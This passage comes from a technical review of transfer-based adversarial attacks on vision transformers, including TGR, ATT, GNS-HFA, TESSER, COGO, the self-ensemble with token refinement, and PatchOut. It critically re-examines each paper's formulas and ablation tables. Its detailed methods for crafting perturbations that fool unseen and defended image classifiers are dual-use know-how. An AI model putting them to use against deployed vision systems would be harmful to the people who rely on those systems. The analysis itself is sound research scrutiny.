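The gradient through the attention path keeps about 0.19 of its strength because it passes through both the map and the QKV layer (0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19). The skip connections, represented by $I$, don't weaken the gradient. Over 12 blocks, a gradient that passes through every MLP therefore shrinks by a factor of nearly 17 million, while one that takes only skip connections keeps its full strength.

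The Skip Gradient Method also favours the skip connections, but this doesn't always improve transfer. In the TGR paper's tests against other transformers, the method improves on momentum by 9 points with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, 25 with PiT-B and 11 with CaiT-S/24, but loses 5 points with Visformer-S, where TGR gains 20. TGR also zeroes some gradients, which may explain the difference, but the tests don't prove this because the two methods don't scale the same layers by the same amounts.

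The component ablation is a second hint that scaling doesn't explain most of TGR's gain. TGR multiplies the QKV gradient by 0.75 and gains 9 points from that component alone. It multiplies the MLP gradient by 0.25 and gains about 1 point. If scaling were the main cause, the stronger reduction would probably give the larger gain, although the two layers do different jobs and may not be comparable.

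The most direct evidence comes from varying $k$. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, attack success rises when $k$ goes from 0 to 1 and falls once $k$ exceeds 3. TGR zeroes nothing at $k = 0$, so if the scaling stayed on in that run, the rise is due to zeroing. The paper's discussion doesn't give the size of the rise. The paper also has no run that zeroes the same number of randomly chosen tokens, so randomly disrupting the backward pass might help just as much as removing extremes.

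The mechanism, whatever it is, isn't specific to tokens. The paper also applied TGR to the feature maps of a ResNet surrogate. TGR beat variance tuning by about 9 points on each of two ordinary CNNs but lost by about 4 points on each of two defended ones.

### Reducing the extremes instead of removing them

Ming and colleagues thought zeroing was too harsh, because the largest gradient may belong to an important feature. Their attack, ATT, reduces it instead. For module $m$ of block $l$, ATT multiplies the extreme token gradients by

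$$\gamma + \lambda\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{\Phi^{(l,m)}}{\Phi^{(l+1,m)}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the variance of the token gradients. They set $\gamma$ to 0.5, so ATT roughly halves the extremes. The second term compares the current block with the one after it, which backpropagation has already passed. If the variance has grown, the factor drops a little below 0.5, and if it has shrunk, the factor rises a little above.

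The adaptive part is very weak at their setting of $\lambda = 0.01$. If the variance quadruples from one block to the next, the square root of the ratio is 2 and the factor becomes 0.49. The variance would have to grow 121-fold for the factor to fall to 0.4.

Ming and colleagues tested this rescaling without their patch dropping or other gradient strategies. The table shows average success rates in percent, excluding the surrogate:

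| Surrogate | Transformers, fixed factor | Transformers, adaptive factor | Ordinary CNNs, fixed | Ordinary CNNs, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 72.5 | 73.5 | 46.2 | 47.5 |
| PiT-B | 81.4 | 84.4 | 70.1 | 72.5 |
| CaiT-S/24 | 87.2 | 89.6 | 62.7 | 66.5 |
| Visformer-S | 67.0 | 67.7 | 70.2 | 72.6 |

The adaptive factor is a small change to the formula, but it helps in every case, by 0.7 to 3.8 points.

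The fixed factor is more useful for comparing scaling with zeroing. From ViT-B/16, it succeeds against transformers 72.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for TGR and 49.9% for momentum. It also beats TGR from the other three surrogates, and on CNNs as well as transformers. If Ming and colleagues really switched everything else off, these runs only halve the extreme gradients and don't weaken whole modules as TGR does. They would then be the best evidence so far that extreme gradients themselves hurt transfer, and that it is better to reduce them than to delete them.

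At least one set of the paper's ablation tables is probably mislabeled. One set switches ATT's edits on and off by module (attention, QKV and MLP), and another switches its strategies on and off (adaptive rescaling, weakening the modules, and attention truncation). These are different experiments, but 95 of their 96 figures are identical. The strategy tables look like the wrong ones. In them, adaptive rescaling from PiT-B reaches 70.1% on transformers with patch dropping, whereas the table above gives 84.4% without patch dropping, which raises success in the paper's main results. The module ablation in the previous section may therefore be sound, but we can't be sure.

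Ming and colleagues' own findings also weaken the variance explanation. They prove that shrinking an outlying gradient lowers the variance of the token gradients, but the proof doesn't cover transfer. When they raised $\lambda$, the variance became smoother across blocks, but transfer didn't always improve. They suspect that too much smoothing destroys information about features, and they concede that the link between lower variance and better transfer has no theoretical support.

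### Are average-sized gradients to blame?

*Enhancing Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers through Gradient Normalization Scaling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reaches what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that "mild" gradients cause the overfitting and TGR's extreme gradients give an attack its strength.

Their Gradient Normalization Scaling (GNS) compares channels. It computes the average absolute gradient $\mu_l$ of each channel $l$, and then the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these averages. Every channel with $\mu_l < \mu + u\sigma$ counts as mild, where $u$ is normally 1. GNS rescales the gradient $g_l$ of each mild channel:

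$$g_l \leftarrow g_l \cdot \tanh\left(\left|\frac{g_l - \mu}{\sigma}\right|\right)$$

If the deviation in this formula uses the channel's average size, as the selection step does, a channel exactly at the mean gets a factor of tanh(0) = 0, which removes it. The factor is 0.76 at one standard deviation below the mean and 0.96 at two. GNS would therefore suppress channels near the mean and leave the smallest ones mostly unchanged.

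To support their claim, Zhu and colleagues removed either the mild or the extreme gradients. Attacks succeeded more often with the mild ones removed than with the extreme ones removed, at every value of $u$ they tried and with both ViT-B/16 and CaiT-S/24, though the gap was under 2 points with CaiT-S/24.

This doesn't contradict TGR, because GNS ranks whole channels against one another, while TGR ranks tokens within a channel. Deleting all the channels with large gradients removes much of the attack's signal, so it unsurprisingly does more harm than deleting weaker channels. TGR deletes only about one value in a hundred from each channel, which could still help even if Zhu and colleagues are right about channels.

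Their explanation of why mild gradients cause overfitting is less convincing. They suggest that small gradients lead to small update steps, which make the attack too sensitive to detail. But their attack, like the others here, keeps only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount.

The full method, GNS-HFA, adds High-Frequency Adaptation (HFA), which changes the frequencies in the image before the surrogate sees it. The ablation uses ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and averages over 15 models, including the surrogate:

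| Version | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 42.2 |
| GNS only | 62.5 |
| HFA only | 62.4 |
| Both | 73.2 |

TGR averages 62.6% in the same paper when calculated the same way, so GNS alone is no better than TGR. The full method's lead depends on HFA, which computes 20 gradients per step instead of one.

The results for different values of $u$ also cast doubt on the idea that average-sized gradients hurt transfer. At $u = -1$, GNS changes only channels more than one standard deviation below the mean. These are at most half the channels, and would be about a sixth if channel sizes were normally distributed. By the reading above, GNS multiplies even these by at least 0.76. Yet the full method still averages 71.5%, only 1.7 points less than at $u = 1$ and 9 points more than HFA alone. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the method isn't sensitive to its settings. But if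 average-sized gradients did hurt transfer, leaving nearly all of them unchanged should lower the average by much more than 1.7 points.

### Weighting tokens by importance

TGR, ATT and GNS use only the gradients to determine what to damp. TESSER, by Guesmi and Shafique, instead uses the length of each token's vector. Based on earlier work on explaining transformers, it treats this length as a sign of how much the token matters to the prediction. The aim is to keep the gradients of important tokens, such as those on the object, and suppress the gradients of background tokens.

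With $\hat\alpha_i$ for the token's length rescaled to run from 0 to 1, TESSER multiplies the gradient of token $i$ by

$$s_i = \gamma_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(1 - \hat\alpha_i)$$

where $\gamma_{\text{base}}$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ lies between 0.4 and 0.65, depending on the surrogate and module. This formula does the reverse of what Guesmi and Shafique describe. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the most important token gets a factor of 0.5 and the least important gets 0.9. The text, the formula and the pseudocode can't all be right, since the text gives important tokens the larger gradients and the other two give them the smaller ones.

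The error may be only in the write-up. But if the experiments used the printed formula, TESSER's success would be evidence that damping the important tokens helps, which is closer to TGR's idea than to TESSER's.

Guesmi and Shafique also offer a proof that their weighting brings the surrogate's gradient closer to the target's. The proof assumes that gradients at important tokens already agree better between models, and that TESSER gives these tokens more weight. The first assumption is most of what the proof needs to show, and the second is false for the formula as printed. They too concede that the link between their token weighting and transfer lacks formal theoretical backing.

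It is also unclear how much token weights can change the attack. Each pixel belongs to a single patch, so multiplying a token's whole gradient by a positive number just before it reaches the pixels would leave the signs of the pixel gradients at that step unchanged. The weights can only matter deeper in the network, where gradients from different tokens and layers have yet to combine.

The ablation can't show how much the weighting contributes. Here is part of it, in percent:

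| Modules with token weighting | Transformers | Ordinary CNNs | Defended CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 29.1 | 19.3 |
| Attention only | 80.1 | 61.1 | 36.1 |
| QKV only | 72.7 | 54.1 | 29.5 |
| MLP only | 71.9 | 59.0 | 36.0 |
| Attention and QKV | 78.4 | 55.4 | 30.3 |
| All three | 86.9 | 74.4 | 53.6 |

The first row matches the plain momentum attack from ViT-B/16, but the last row is an average over four surrogates, most of which transfer better than ViT-B/16. The difference between the two rows therefore reflects both the method and the change of surrogate. Adding QKV weighting to attention weighting also lowers all three success rates, so the gains from the modules are not additive.

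TESSER's overall lead over ATT against transformers is smaller than the 7.2 points that Guesmi and Shafique report, because their averages include the surrogate for TESSER but not for ATT. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, excluding it lowers TESSER's average from 83.2% to 80.8%, compared with 77.4% for ATT. Across the four surrogates, the lead falls to 4.6 points. That is still a decent improvement, but TESSER also blurs the image at each step, so the gain may not come from token weighting.

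### High frequencies or low ones?

HFA and the blur in TESSER are based on opposing ideas about image frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and gradual changes in brightness, while high frequencies carry edges and fine texture.

Zhu and colleagues say that vision transformers focus more on high frequencies than CNNs do, based on a visualisation comparing CaiT-S/24 with ResNet-101. At each step, HFA makes 20 altered copies of the image. To make each one, it adds noise to the image, converts it to frequencies, multiplies them by random numbers and a fixed mask, and converts the result back. The mask multiplies the lowest frequency by about 0.25 and the highest by nearly 1. The attack then follows the average gradient of the copies.

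Averaging over random copies is a common way to improve transfer, so HFA's gain doesn't show that emphasizing high frequencies helps. A better comparison is with SSA, the generic frequency-based attack on which Zhu and colleagues based HFA. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, SSA averages 66.8% over the same 15 models, more than the 62.4% for HFA alone. The emphasis on high frequencies therefore doesn't seem to help by itself. The full attack does only about a point worse with 5 copies than with all 20.

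Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization*, take the other side. They accept that vision transformers are vulnerable to high-frequency changes, but say that the response to such changes varies between models. What the models share, on their view, is a reliance on middle and low frequencies to classify images. Their attack, COGO, therefore strengthens the frequencies that carry the most energy, which in photographs are mostly low:

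$$X' = X \cdot (1 + \gamma E)$$

Here $X$ is the image in the frequency domain, $E$ is its energy map scaled to a maximum of 1, and $\gamma$ is 1. In COGO's ablation, this step and the accompanying noise raise the success rate on transformers from 46.6% to 72.6%. COGO's other part, which weakens gradients it classifies as redundant or specific to the surrogate, reaches 62.4% alone, and the two together reach 78.0%.

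However, COGO also keeps HFA's mask. If the strongest coefficient is the lowest frequency, COGO doubles it and the mask then cuts the result to a quarter, so it ends up at half its original strength while the highest frequencies stay roughly as they were. COGO still weakens low frequencies, though less than HFA does, so its results are a poor test of which frequencies matter.

TESSER shifts perturbations further towards low frequencies. Guesmi and Shafique argue that high-frequency perturbations exploit details of one model, so they blur the image slightly with a Gaussian filter before passing it to the surrogate. The blur also smooths the gradient during backpropagation. In their measurements, high frequencies hold 53 to 56% of the perturbation's energy for ATT, 52 to 55% with token weighting, and 45 to 47% with the blur as well.

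TESSER's ablation also varies the strength of the blur, measured as its standard deviation in pixels. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, going from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the attack's success on transformers from 83.2% to 81.2% but raises it on ordinary CNNs from 58.8% to 61.8% and on defended CNNs from 46.6% to 52.3%. Success on defended CNNs rises with all four surrogates, by 6 to 15 points, which is good evidence that more blur helps against them. The ablation has no run without blur, so it doesn't show how much of TESSER's total gain comes from blurring.

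HFA and TESSER can both work even though their explanations conflict. HFA changes the frequencies of the surrogate's input image and averages over many random versions, while TESSER smooths the perturbation itself. Deciding between the explanations would require running the same attack with the same number of gradients per step and changing only which frequencies it emphasises.

### The methods side by side

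Gao and colleagues ran momentum, TGR, GNS-HFA and ATT in the same set-up, with half the usual perturbation budget. They were promoting their own attack, so COGO's lead deserves some caution, but they had no obvious stake in how the others ranked. These are average success rates, in percent, on five transformers other than the surrogate:

| Surrogate | Momentum | TGR | GNS-HFA | ATT | COGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
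| ViT-B/16 | 47.5 | 53.0 | 61.8 | 63.5 | 74.4 |
| DeiT-B | 73.3 | 83.5 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 89.0 |
| CaiT-S/24 | 55.2 | 80.3 | 81.2 | 80.6 | 85.8 |
| Visformer-S | 25.9 | 42.0 | 59.0 | 46.4 | 66.9 |

TGR beats momentum with every surrogate, so its benefit doesn't depend on the original paper's tests. The gain ranges from 5.5 points with ViT-B/16 to 25 points with CaiT-S/24. In the TGR paper, the gain with ViT-B/16 on the same five targets is about 20 points. The smaller budget may explain part of the difference.

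GNS-HFA and ATT improve on TGR by less than 2 points with DeiT-B and CaiT-S/24, but by much more with ViT-B/16. With Visformer-S, GNS-HFA is 17 points ahead of TGR. However, GNS-HFA averages many gradients at every step and TGR uses one, so that lead is weak evidence that GNS-HFA's way of damping gradients is better.

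## What is gained by attacking the class token of every block?

PNA, TGR and ATT change how the gradient travels back through the surrogate, but all three start it from the class token after the last block. Naseer and colleagues start it from the class token of every block, so that one model can act as an ensemble of twelve. They call this the self-ensemble.

### From one classifier to twelve

Write $z_k^{cls}$ for the class token after block $k$, and $g$ for the model's final normalisation layer together with its classifier. An ordinary attack uses only $g(z_{12}^{cls})$. The self-ensemble applies the same $g$ after every block:

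$$F_k(x) = g(z_k^{cls}), \qquad k = 1, \dots, 12$$

$F_{12}$ is the surrogate's usual output. The other eleven classifiers need no new weights and almost no computation. In DeiT-B, each one takes 768 × 1,000 multiplications, while a single transformer block takes about 1.4 billion.

The attack tries to make as many of the classifiers wrong as it can. The paper prints this objective:

$$\max_{x'} \sum_{k=1}^{12} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max F_k(x') \neq y\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

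The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when classifier $k$ gives a wrong label and 0 when it gives the right one. A gradient attack can't use this sum directly. The count doesn't respond to small changes in the image until a label flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Elsewhere the paper describes a "joint loss" over the outputs of the blocks, and it gives cross-entropy as its example of a conventional loss. The natural reading is that the attack adds up twelve cross-entropy losses:

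$$J_{SE}(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{12} J(F_k(x), y)$$

where $J$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label.

The sum changes what each block receives during backpropagation. Let $G_k$ be the total gradient at the tokens after block $k$, and $e_k$ the part that comes from that block's own classifier. Then

$$G_k = e_k + \left(\frac{\partial z_{k+1}}{\partial z_k}\right)^{\!\top} G_{k+1}, \qquad G_{12} = e_{12}$$

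In an ordinary attack, $e_{12}$ is the only nonzero term. In the self-ensemble, every block adds its own nonzero term, and the gradient from block 4 passes through only four blocks to reach the image. The self-ensemble starts new gradients at shallow depth, whereas the Virtual Dense Connection attack gives deep gradients a shorter path back.

### Why the early blocks add little

Naseer and colleagues measured how accurately each of these classifiers labels ImageNet images. In the DeiT models, the classifiers at blocks 1 to 6 label almost no images correctly.

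This happens because DeiT's training adjusts the weights according to the final class token alone, so nothing forces the earlier class tokens into a form that the classifier can use. The token after block 3 may hold plenty of information about the image, but in directions that the classifier doesn't use. Class tokens from later blocks work better, probably because the skip connections carry much of their content to the end unchanged.

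Under the printed objective, a classifier that already gives the wrong label counts as a success before the attack starts, so there is nothing to gain from it. Cross-entropy treats the same classifier quite differently. The derivative of the loss with respect to the true label's score is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s_y} = p_y - 1$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the true label. If the last block gives the true label a probability of 0.9, the derivative is −0.1. If the classifier at block 3 spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes, the derivative is −0.999, about ten times as large. At the first step, then, the classifiers that know least about the image can send back the strongest signal. The imbalance fades once the attack starts to fool the later blocks, since their $p_y$ drops too.

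The layers between the classifier's scores and the pixels determine how much of each gradient reaches the pixels. But if the attack uses cross-entropy, the early blocks "add little" because their gradients are uninformative, not because they are small. Running the self-ensemble on blocks 7 to 12 alone would show whether the early blocks are harmless or weaken the attack.

### Token refinement

Naseer and colleagues deal with the weak classifiers by training a small module for each block. The module sits between the block's normalised output and the shared classifier, and has two parts:

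1. It arranges the patch tokens back into their 14 × 14 grid, passes them through a convolutional block, and averages the result into one vector.
2. It passes the class token through a linear layer, which can rotate and rescale it into the form that the classifier expects.

The module adds the two vectors and gives the sum to the classifier. The patch tokens matter because a block's class token may have missed some of the information they hold.

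To train the modules, the attacker freezes all the original weights and makes one pass through the ImageNet training set. For DeiT-B this takes less than a day on a single V100 graphics card. The training makes the early classifiers far more accurate, so the attack has more correct predictions to change.

Besides changing the alignment of the class tokens, refinement makes the loss depend directly on the patch tokens at every depth, and the gradient passes back through convolutions. A transformer with convolutional modules attached may be a better surrogate for attacking convolutional networks regardless of how its class tokens are aligned.

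### How much does each part gain?

These are the success rates, in percent, of images made on DeiT-B and tested on ResNet-152:

| Where the attack computes its loss | Momentum | Momentum + input diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Last class token only | 44.66 | 59.14 |
| Self-ensemble | 54.30 | 78.36 |
| Self-ensemble with refined tokens | 70.18 | 84.92 |

The whole method gains about 25.5 points in both columns, but how much each part contributes differs between them. With momentum alone, the self-ensemble gains 9.6 points and refinement adds another 15.9. With input diversity, the self-ensemble gains 19.2 and refinement adds 6.6. With 5,000 test images, none of these gains is plausibly due to chance.

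Refinement gains less in the second column mostly because fewer failures are left to remove. It removes 35% of the remaining failures in the first column and 30% in the second. The self-ensemble's gain, however, doubles in the second column even though there is less room for improvement. Input diversity and the self-ensemble together add 33.7 points to plain momentum, while their separate gains total only 24.1. This may be because resizing and padding average away some of the uninformative gradient from the early blocks, but this is a guess.

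The self-ensemble alone barely improves transfer from DeiT-T, the smallest surrogate. This may be because the class tokens before the last block hold less useful information for an attack in a small model.

This difference helps to explain why DeiT-B was no better a surrogate than DeiT-T under the plain momentum attack. With the self-ensemble, DeiT-B is well ahead. Its weights are the same in both runs, so its features must already have been good enough to transfer, and the plain attack failed to use them. The results with refinement are weaker evidence for this, because refinement adds newly trained weights to the surrogate.

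Ignoring the earlier class tokens can't be the only cause of the ordinary attack's poor transfer, though. PNA and TGR also ignore those tokens, yet both transfer considerably better than plain momentum.

### Detection and segmentation

Naseer and colleagues also tested their images on two models that don't classify images. The first was DETR, an object detector, which they tested on photographs from the COCO dataset. They measured the damage by the fall in mean average precision, which scores both the boxes a detector draws and their labels. The second was DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, whose attention maps can pick out the main object in a picture. For DINO they used the Jaccard index, which is the overlap between the predicted and true object regions divided by the total area they cover.

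These images don't come with ImageNet labels, so the attack used the surrogate's prediction on the clean image as the label. The self-ensemble with refined tokens did more damage than the ordinary attack on both tasks. These tests used the full method, so they don't show whether the self-ensemble would be enough without the extra training.

The results show that the perturbations do more than push an image across one classifier's decision boundary, but are less convincing as evidence of transfer to unrelated models, because both targets share training images with the surrogate. DETR's usual backbone is a ResNet that starts from ImageNet weights, and DINO learns from ImageNet images without their labels.

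### Does it work on other transformers?

DeiT is a convenient surrogate for this attack, since it has a class token of constant length in every block. Wei and colleagues ran the self-ensemble from four surrogates, ViT-B/16, PiT-B, CaiT-S/24 and Visformer-S, and found a much smaller benefit. These are average success rates, in percent:

| Targets | Basic iterative | Basic iterative + self-ensemble | Momentum |
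|---|---|---|---|
| Eight transformers | 26.2 | 32.2 | 49.1 |
| Four ordinary CNNs | 14.2 | 15.0 | 35.6 |
| Three defended CNNs | 6.2 | 7.0 | 21.5 |

The self-ensemble gains less than a point against either kind of CNN. Wei and colleagues attribute this to a lack of class tokens, and they are right that there is little or nothing to attack in CaiT-S/24 and Visformer-S.

But the shortage of class tokens can't be the whole explanation. It is a property of the surrogate, so it should reduce the gain against every target. In the same results, the gain varies enormously between targets that faced images from the same four surrogates:

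| Target | Basic iterative | With self-ensemble | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | 33.5 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| ConViT-B | 35.3 | 46.0 | 10.7 |
| TNT-S | 32.1 | 37.9 | 5.7 |
| LeViT-256 | 20.5 | 21.7 | 1.3 |

Of these four targets, LeViT is the most like a CNN, with convolutions at the start and a token grid that shrinks through the network. Visformer-S and PiT-B also borrow from CNN design, and the results against them follow the same pattern. The self-ensemble gains 2.2 points against Visformer-S and loses 0.9 against PiT-B. So its perturbations here seem to transfer mainly to models built like the original ViT.

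The gain against DeiT-B also suggests that at least one surrogate besides ViT-B/16 benefited. If the other three had gained nothing, ViT-B/16 would have had to gain 47 points to bring the average gain to 11.7.

Averaging over unsuitable surrogates doesn't fully explain the poor CNN results either. The average gain against the ResNet-152 in these tests is 0.8 points. Even if all of it came from ViT-B/16 and the other three surrogates gained nothing, ViT-B/16 would have gained about 3 points, far below the 9.6 that Naseer and colleagues report from DeiT-B.

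Much of the gap more likely comes from the base attack. Wei and colleagues added the self-ensemble to the basic iterative attack, without momentum. In the results from DeiT-B, the self-ensemble gained 9.6 points on top of momentum and 19.2 on top of momentum with input diversity. If its gain grows with the strength of the base attack, it should be smallest on the basic iterative attack, the weakest of the three. The low scores therefore fairly measure the self-ensemble without momentum, but not as an attacker would use it. The momentum column in the table above also doesn't show that momentum is a better choice than the self-ensemble, because an attacker can use both.

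### Can averaged patch tokens take over?

When a model has no class token, Naseer and colleagues use the average of its patch tokens instead. They tested this substitute with MLP-Mixer as the surrogate, which mixes patches using small fully connected networks rather than attention.

The test shows that the attack can run without a class token, but MLP-Mixer is about the easiest case. Its classifier is trained on averaged patch tokens, and its tokens have the same length at every layer, so the classifier can be applied at any depth.

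Swin meets only the first of these conditions. Its tokens double in length from stage to stage, and the classifier accepts only the longest, which are in the last two blocks. The attack would have two classifiers instead of twelve unless someone trained adapters for the earlier stages. CaiT's patch tokens have the right length in every layer, but its classifier was trained only on class tokens. Naseer and colleagues used Swin as a target, not a surrogate, so their test doesn't settle the dispute over the models that Wei and colleagues had in mind.

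The token refinement modules could in principle serve as adapters, since they already turn patch tokens into something the classifier can use. The attack would then apply more widely, but it would depend on training data.

### Is the extra training fair?

Wei and colleagues left token refinement out of their comparison on the grounds that it needs the ImageNet training set and extra computation, while the other attacks need neither.

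Training the surrogate requires little effort. ImageNet is available to researchers, and the training takes a day on one graphics card and is done only once per surrogate, whereas variance tuning computes extra gradients at every step for every image. Even if this training makes a comparison between attacks unfair, that wouldn't deter a real attacker from doing it.

The objection is stronger when applied to the interpretation of the results. When an attack uses extra training, its gain could come from the class tokens, the convolutional modules or the training itself. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows how much training alone can improve transfer. It includes the Distribution Relevant Attack, which fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of the training images more closely. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, which has no class tokens, this fine-tuning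 raises the momentum attack's success rate against the benchmark's vision transformer from 14.5% to 75.3%.

Training a surrogate doesn't always help this much. The Meta-Transfer Attack, which also trains its own surrogate, reaches only 20.4% against the same transformer. Still, an attack that uses the training set should be compared with others that do. A good control for refinement would be an ordinary attack on DeiT-B after one epoch of other fine-tuning, or an attack through the trained module at the last block only.

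The benchmark doesn't provide this control, because it runs the refined attack from that attack's own trained surrogate and most of the other transformer attacks from an unmodified ViT. The refined attack averages 69.2% on four ordinary CNNs.

### Later attacks on intermediate tokens

Recent attacks still use the tokens inside the network, but some no longer pass them to a classifier. The tokens of deep transformers are known to become more alike from block to block. The Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation attack (FDAP) changes the image to make this happen sooner, by reducing the diversity of the features in the middle layers. This objective needs no class token, so the objection about PiT and Visformer doesn't apply.

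However, FDAP doesn't transfer especially well. In Wang and colleagues' tests with a ViT as the surrogate, its success rate averages 46.4% against PiT, Visformer and Swin and 53.7% against four ordinary CNNs, which is 13 and 5 points lower than PNA with PatchOut. Making the tokens alike fools the surrogate 99.3% of the time, but other models seem to depend on token diversity in different ways.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* uses intermediate tokens differently. Its Momentum Token Embedding keeps a record of token embeddings from earlier steps of the attack and uses it to stabilize the current forward pass, much as the momentum attack does with gradients. The loss still comes from the end of the network, so the method makes the tokens more stable but doesn't attack them separately.

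The approach that differs most from the self-ensemble does not use labels. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) trains a generator, a network that produces a perturbation in one pass, to disrupt the token features of vision transformers that were trained without labels. It assumes that these transformers capture meaning and position throughout their layers, whereas features learned from labels are tied to human-assigned categories. If so, the early layers are useful without extra trained modules.

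Wang and colleagues list this attack as DSVA. It averages 84.5% against their four ordinary CNNs but only 51.9% against PiT, Visformer and Swin. This puts it 14 points ahead of ATT on the CNNs and 23 points behind on the transformers. The two attacks use different surrogates, and DSVA also uses a trained generator, so its lead on the CNNs may not come from its choice of features.

The ensemble idea has also moved on from the blocks of one model to several altered transformers, as in *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025).

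## Does it help to perturb only some patches at each step?

PatchOut, the other half of Wei and colleagues' dual attack, changes the surrogate's input, whereas the self-ensemble changes where the gradient starts. At each step, PatchOut picks 130 of the input's 196 patches at random, adds the perturbation to those, and leaves the rest clean.

### One step of PatchOut

Write $\delta$ for the perturbation so far, and $M$ for a mask that is 1 on the chosen patches and 0 on the others. Each step then runs as follows:

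1. Draw a new random set of 130 patches.
2. Compute the surrogate's loss on $x + M \odot \delta$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to $\delta$. It is zero on the 66 unchosen patches, because their perturbation had no effect on the loss.
4. Move the pixels by one step and clip them to the budget.

The finished image is $x + \delta$, with the perturbation on every patch. The surrogate never sees it during the attack.

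With PatchOut, ViT-B/16 still processes all 197 tokens, and attention can still use the clean patches, so the chosen patches have to raise the loss while a third of the image is unaltered. PatchOut also doesn't rely on anything inside the transformer, since any classifier accepts an image with clean squares in it. For example, it runs on PiT-B even though PiT-B's 31 by 31 tokens don't line up with PatchOut's 14 by 14 grid.

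Wei and colleagues compare the method to dropout, which switches off random units during training so that a network can't depend on any one of them. They also credit the input diversity attack, in which varying the surrogate's input reduced overfitting.

### Ten patches at a time

In a preliminary experiment, Wei and colleagues optimised the perturbation on ten random patches, about 5% of the image, then on another ten, and stacked the results. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, the stacked perturbations transferred better on average to seven other transformers than perturbations optimised on the whole image.

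They take this as evidence that varied inputs reduce overfitting. But their chart compares the attacks by number of updates. Twenty updates of ten patches change each patch only about once on average, while twenty whole-image updates change every patch twenty times. The basic iterative attack is known to transfer worse with more steps, so the whole-image attack may have transferred less well partly because it ran for too many steps.

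They also tried 10, 40, 70, 100, 130, 160 and 196 patches per step, and 130 worked best. With all 196, PatchOut is just the basic iterative attack. With very few, ten steps are not enough to build a strong perturbation. At 10 patches per step, about 59% of patches are never chosen. The best number probably depends on the number of steps, so an attack with 100 steps might do better with fewer patches per step.

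### PatchOut and the L2 term

The dual attack has a third component, which is easy to overlook because the paper puts it in the same formula as PatchOut:

$$\max_{\delta}\; J(x + M \odot \delta,\, y) + \lambda \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The L2 norm $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, so the extra term favors perturbations that are larger overall within the same per-pixel limit. Wei and colleagues credit the term, which is not specific to transformers, to *Going Far Boosts Attack Transferability, but Do Not Do It* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2021). They tried five values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 10 and chose 0.1.

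Their ablation, from ViT-B/16 and without momentum, separates the two components. These are average success rates in percent:

| Attack | Other transformers | Ordinary CNNs | Defended CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 26.97 | 10.63 | 5.50 |
| + PatchOut | 34.92 | 12.55 | 7.07 |
| + L2 term | 37.79 | 16.55 | 10.00 |
| + PatchOut and L2 term | 48.82 | 24.55 | 14.67 |
| + L2 term and PNA | 49.69 | 22.36 | 13.54 |
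| + all three | 59.15 | 36.23 | 23.87 |

PatchOut alone gains 8 points on transformers but only about 2 on either kind of CNN. The L2 term, which is the generic component of the pair, does better alone in every column.

PatchOut helps more when combined with the other components. Adding it to the L2 term gains 11.0 points on transformers, 8.0 on ordinary CNNs and 4.7 on defended CNNs. Adding it to both the L2 term and PNA gains 9.5, 13.9 and 10.3 points, respectively. The ablation has no run with PatchOut and PNA but without the L2 term, so it can't show how much of these larger gains depends on that term.

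### How much of the budget does PatchOut use?

One likely reason for the weak result of PatchOut alone is that it leaves much of the perturbation budget unused. Ten steps of 130 patches update each of the 196 patches 6.63 times on average. With steps of size 1.6, a pixel can move at most 10.6 on average, out of an allowed 16. Only about 1.6% of patches, or about three per image, are chosen in all ten steps and could reach the limit.

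These are ceilings, since steps in opposite directions cancel. The basic iterative attack doesn't use its whole perturbation budget either. PatchOut's ceiling is a third lower than the basic attack's, yet it transfers better, which suggests that its gain doesn't come from larger perturbations.

The L2 term restores most of the lost movement. Its gradient is $\lambda\,\delta / \|\delta\|_2$, which points away from the clean pixel value. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so if all of them have moved equally far, the L2 gradient for each is only 0.1 / 388, or about 0.00026. On a chosen patch, it decides a pixel's direction only where the loss gradient is weaker than that. But the loss gradient is zero on an unchosen patch, so the sign function turns the small L2 gradient into a full step of 1.6. A pixel that has started to move therefore keeps moving even when PatchOut leaves out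 its patch.

A patch now loses only the steps before its first selection, which average about half a step. The mean ceiling rises from 10.6 to 15.2.

This calculation assumes that the L2 term applies to the whole perturbation, as in the formula above, and that the update keeps only the sign of the gradient. If the L2 term applied only to the masked part, unchosen patches would not change. The paper's pseudocode omits the sign function, but a step size of 1.6 makes little sense without it.

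### What momentum changes

Momentum has much the same effect on unchosen patches. The running total $g$ survives a step in which the current gradient is zero, and its sign stays the same:

| Update | Pixel in an unchosen patch | Average ceiling (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient only | Stays put | 10.6 |
| Loss gradient and L2 term | Keeps moving away from its clean value | 15.2 |
| Loss gradient with momentum | Keeps moving in the direction of the running total | 15.2 |

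With momentum, nearly every patch changes at every step after the first few, so "perturbing only some patches" is a poor description. PatchOut selects which patches are perturbed in the surrogate's input, and so which ones get new gradient information.

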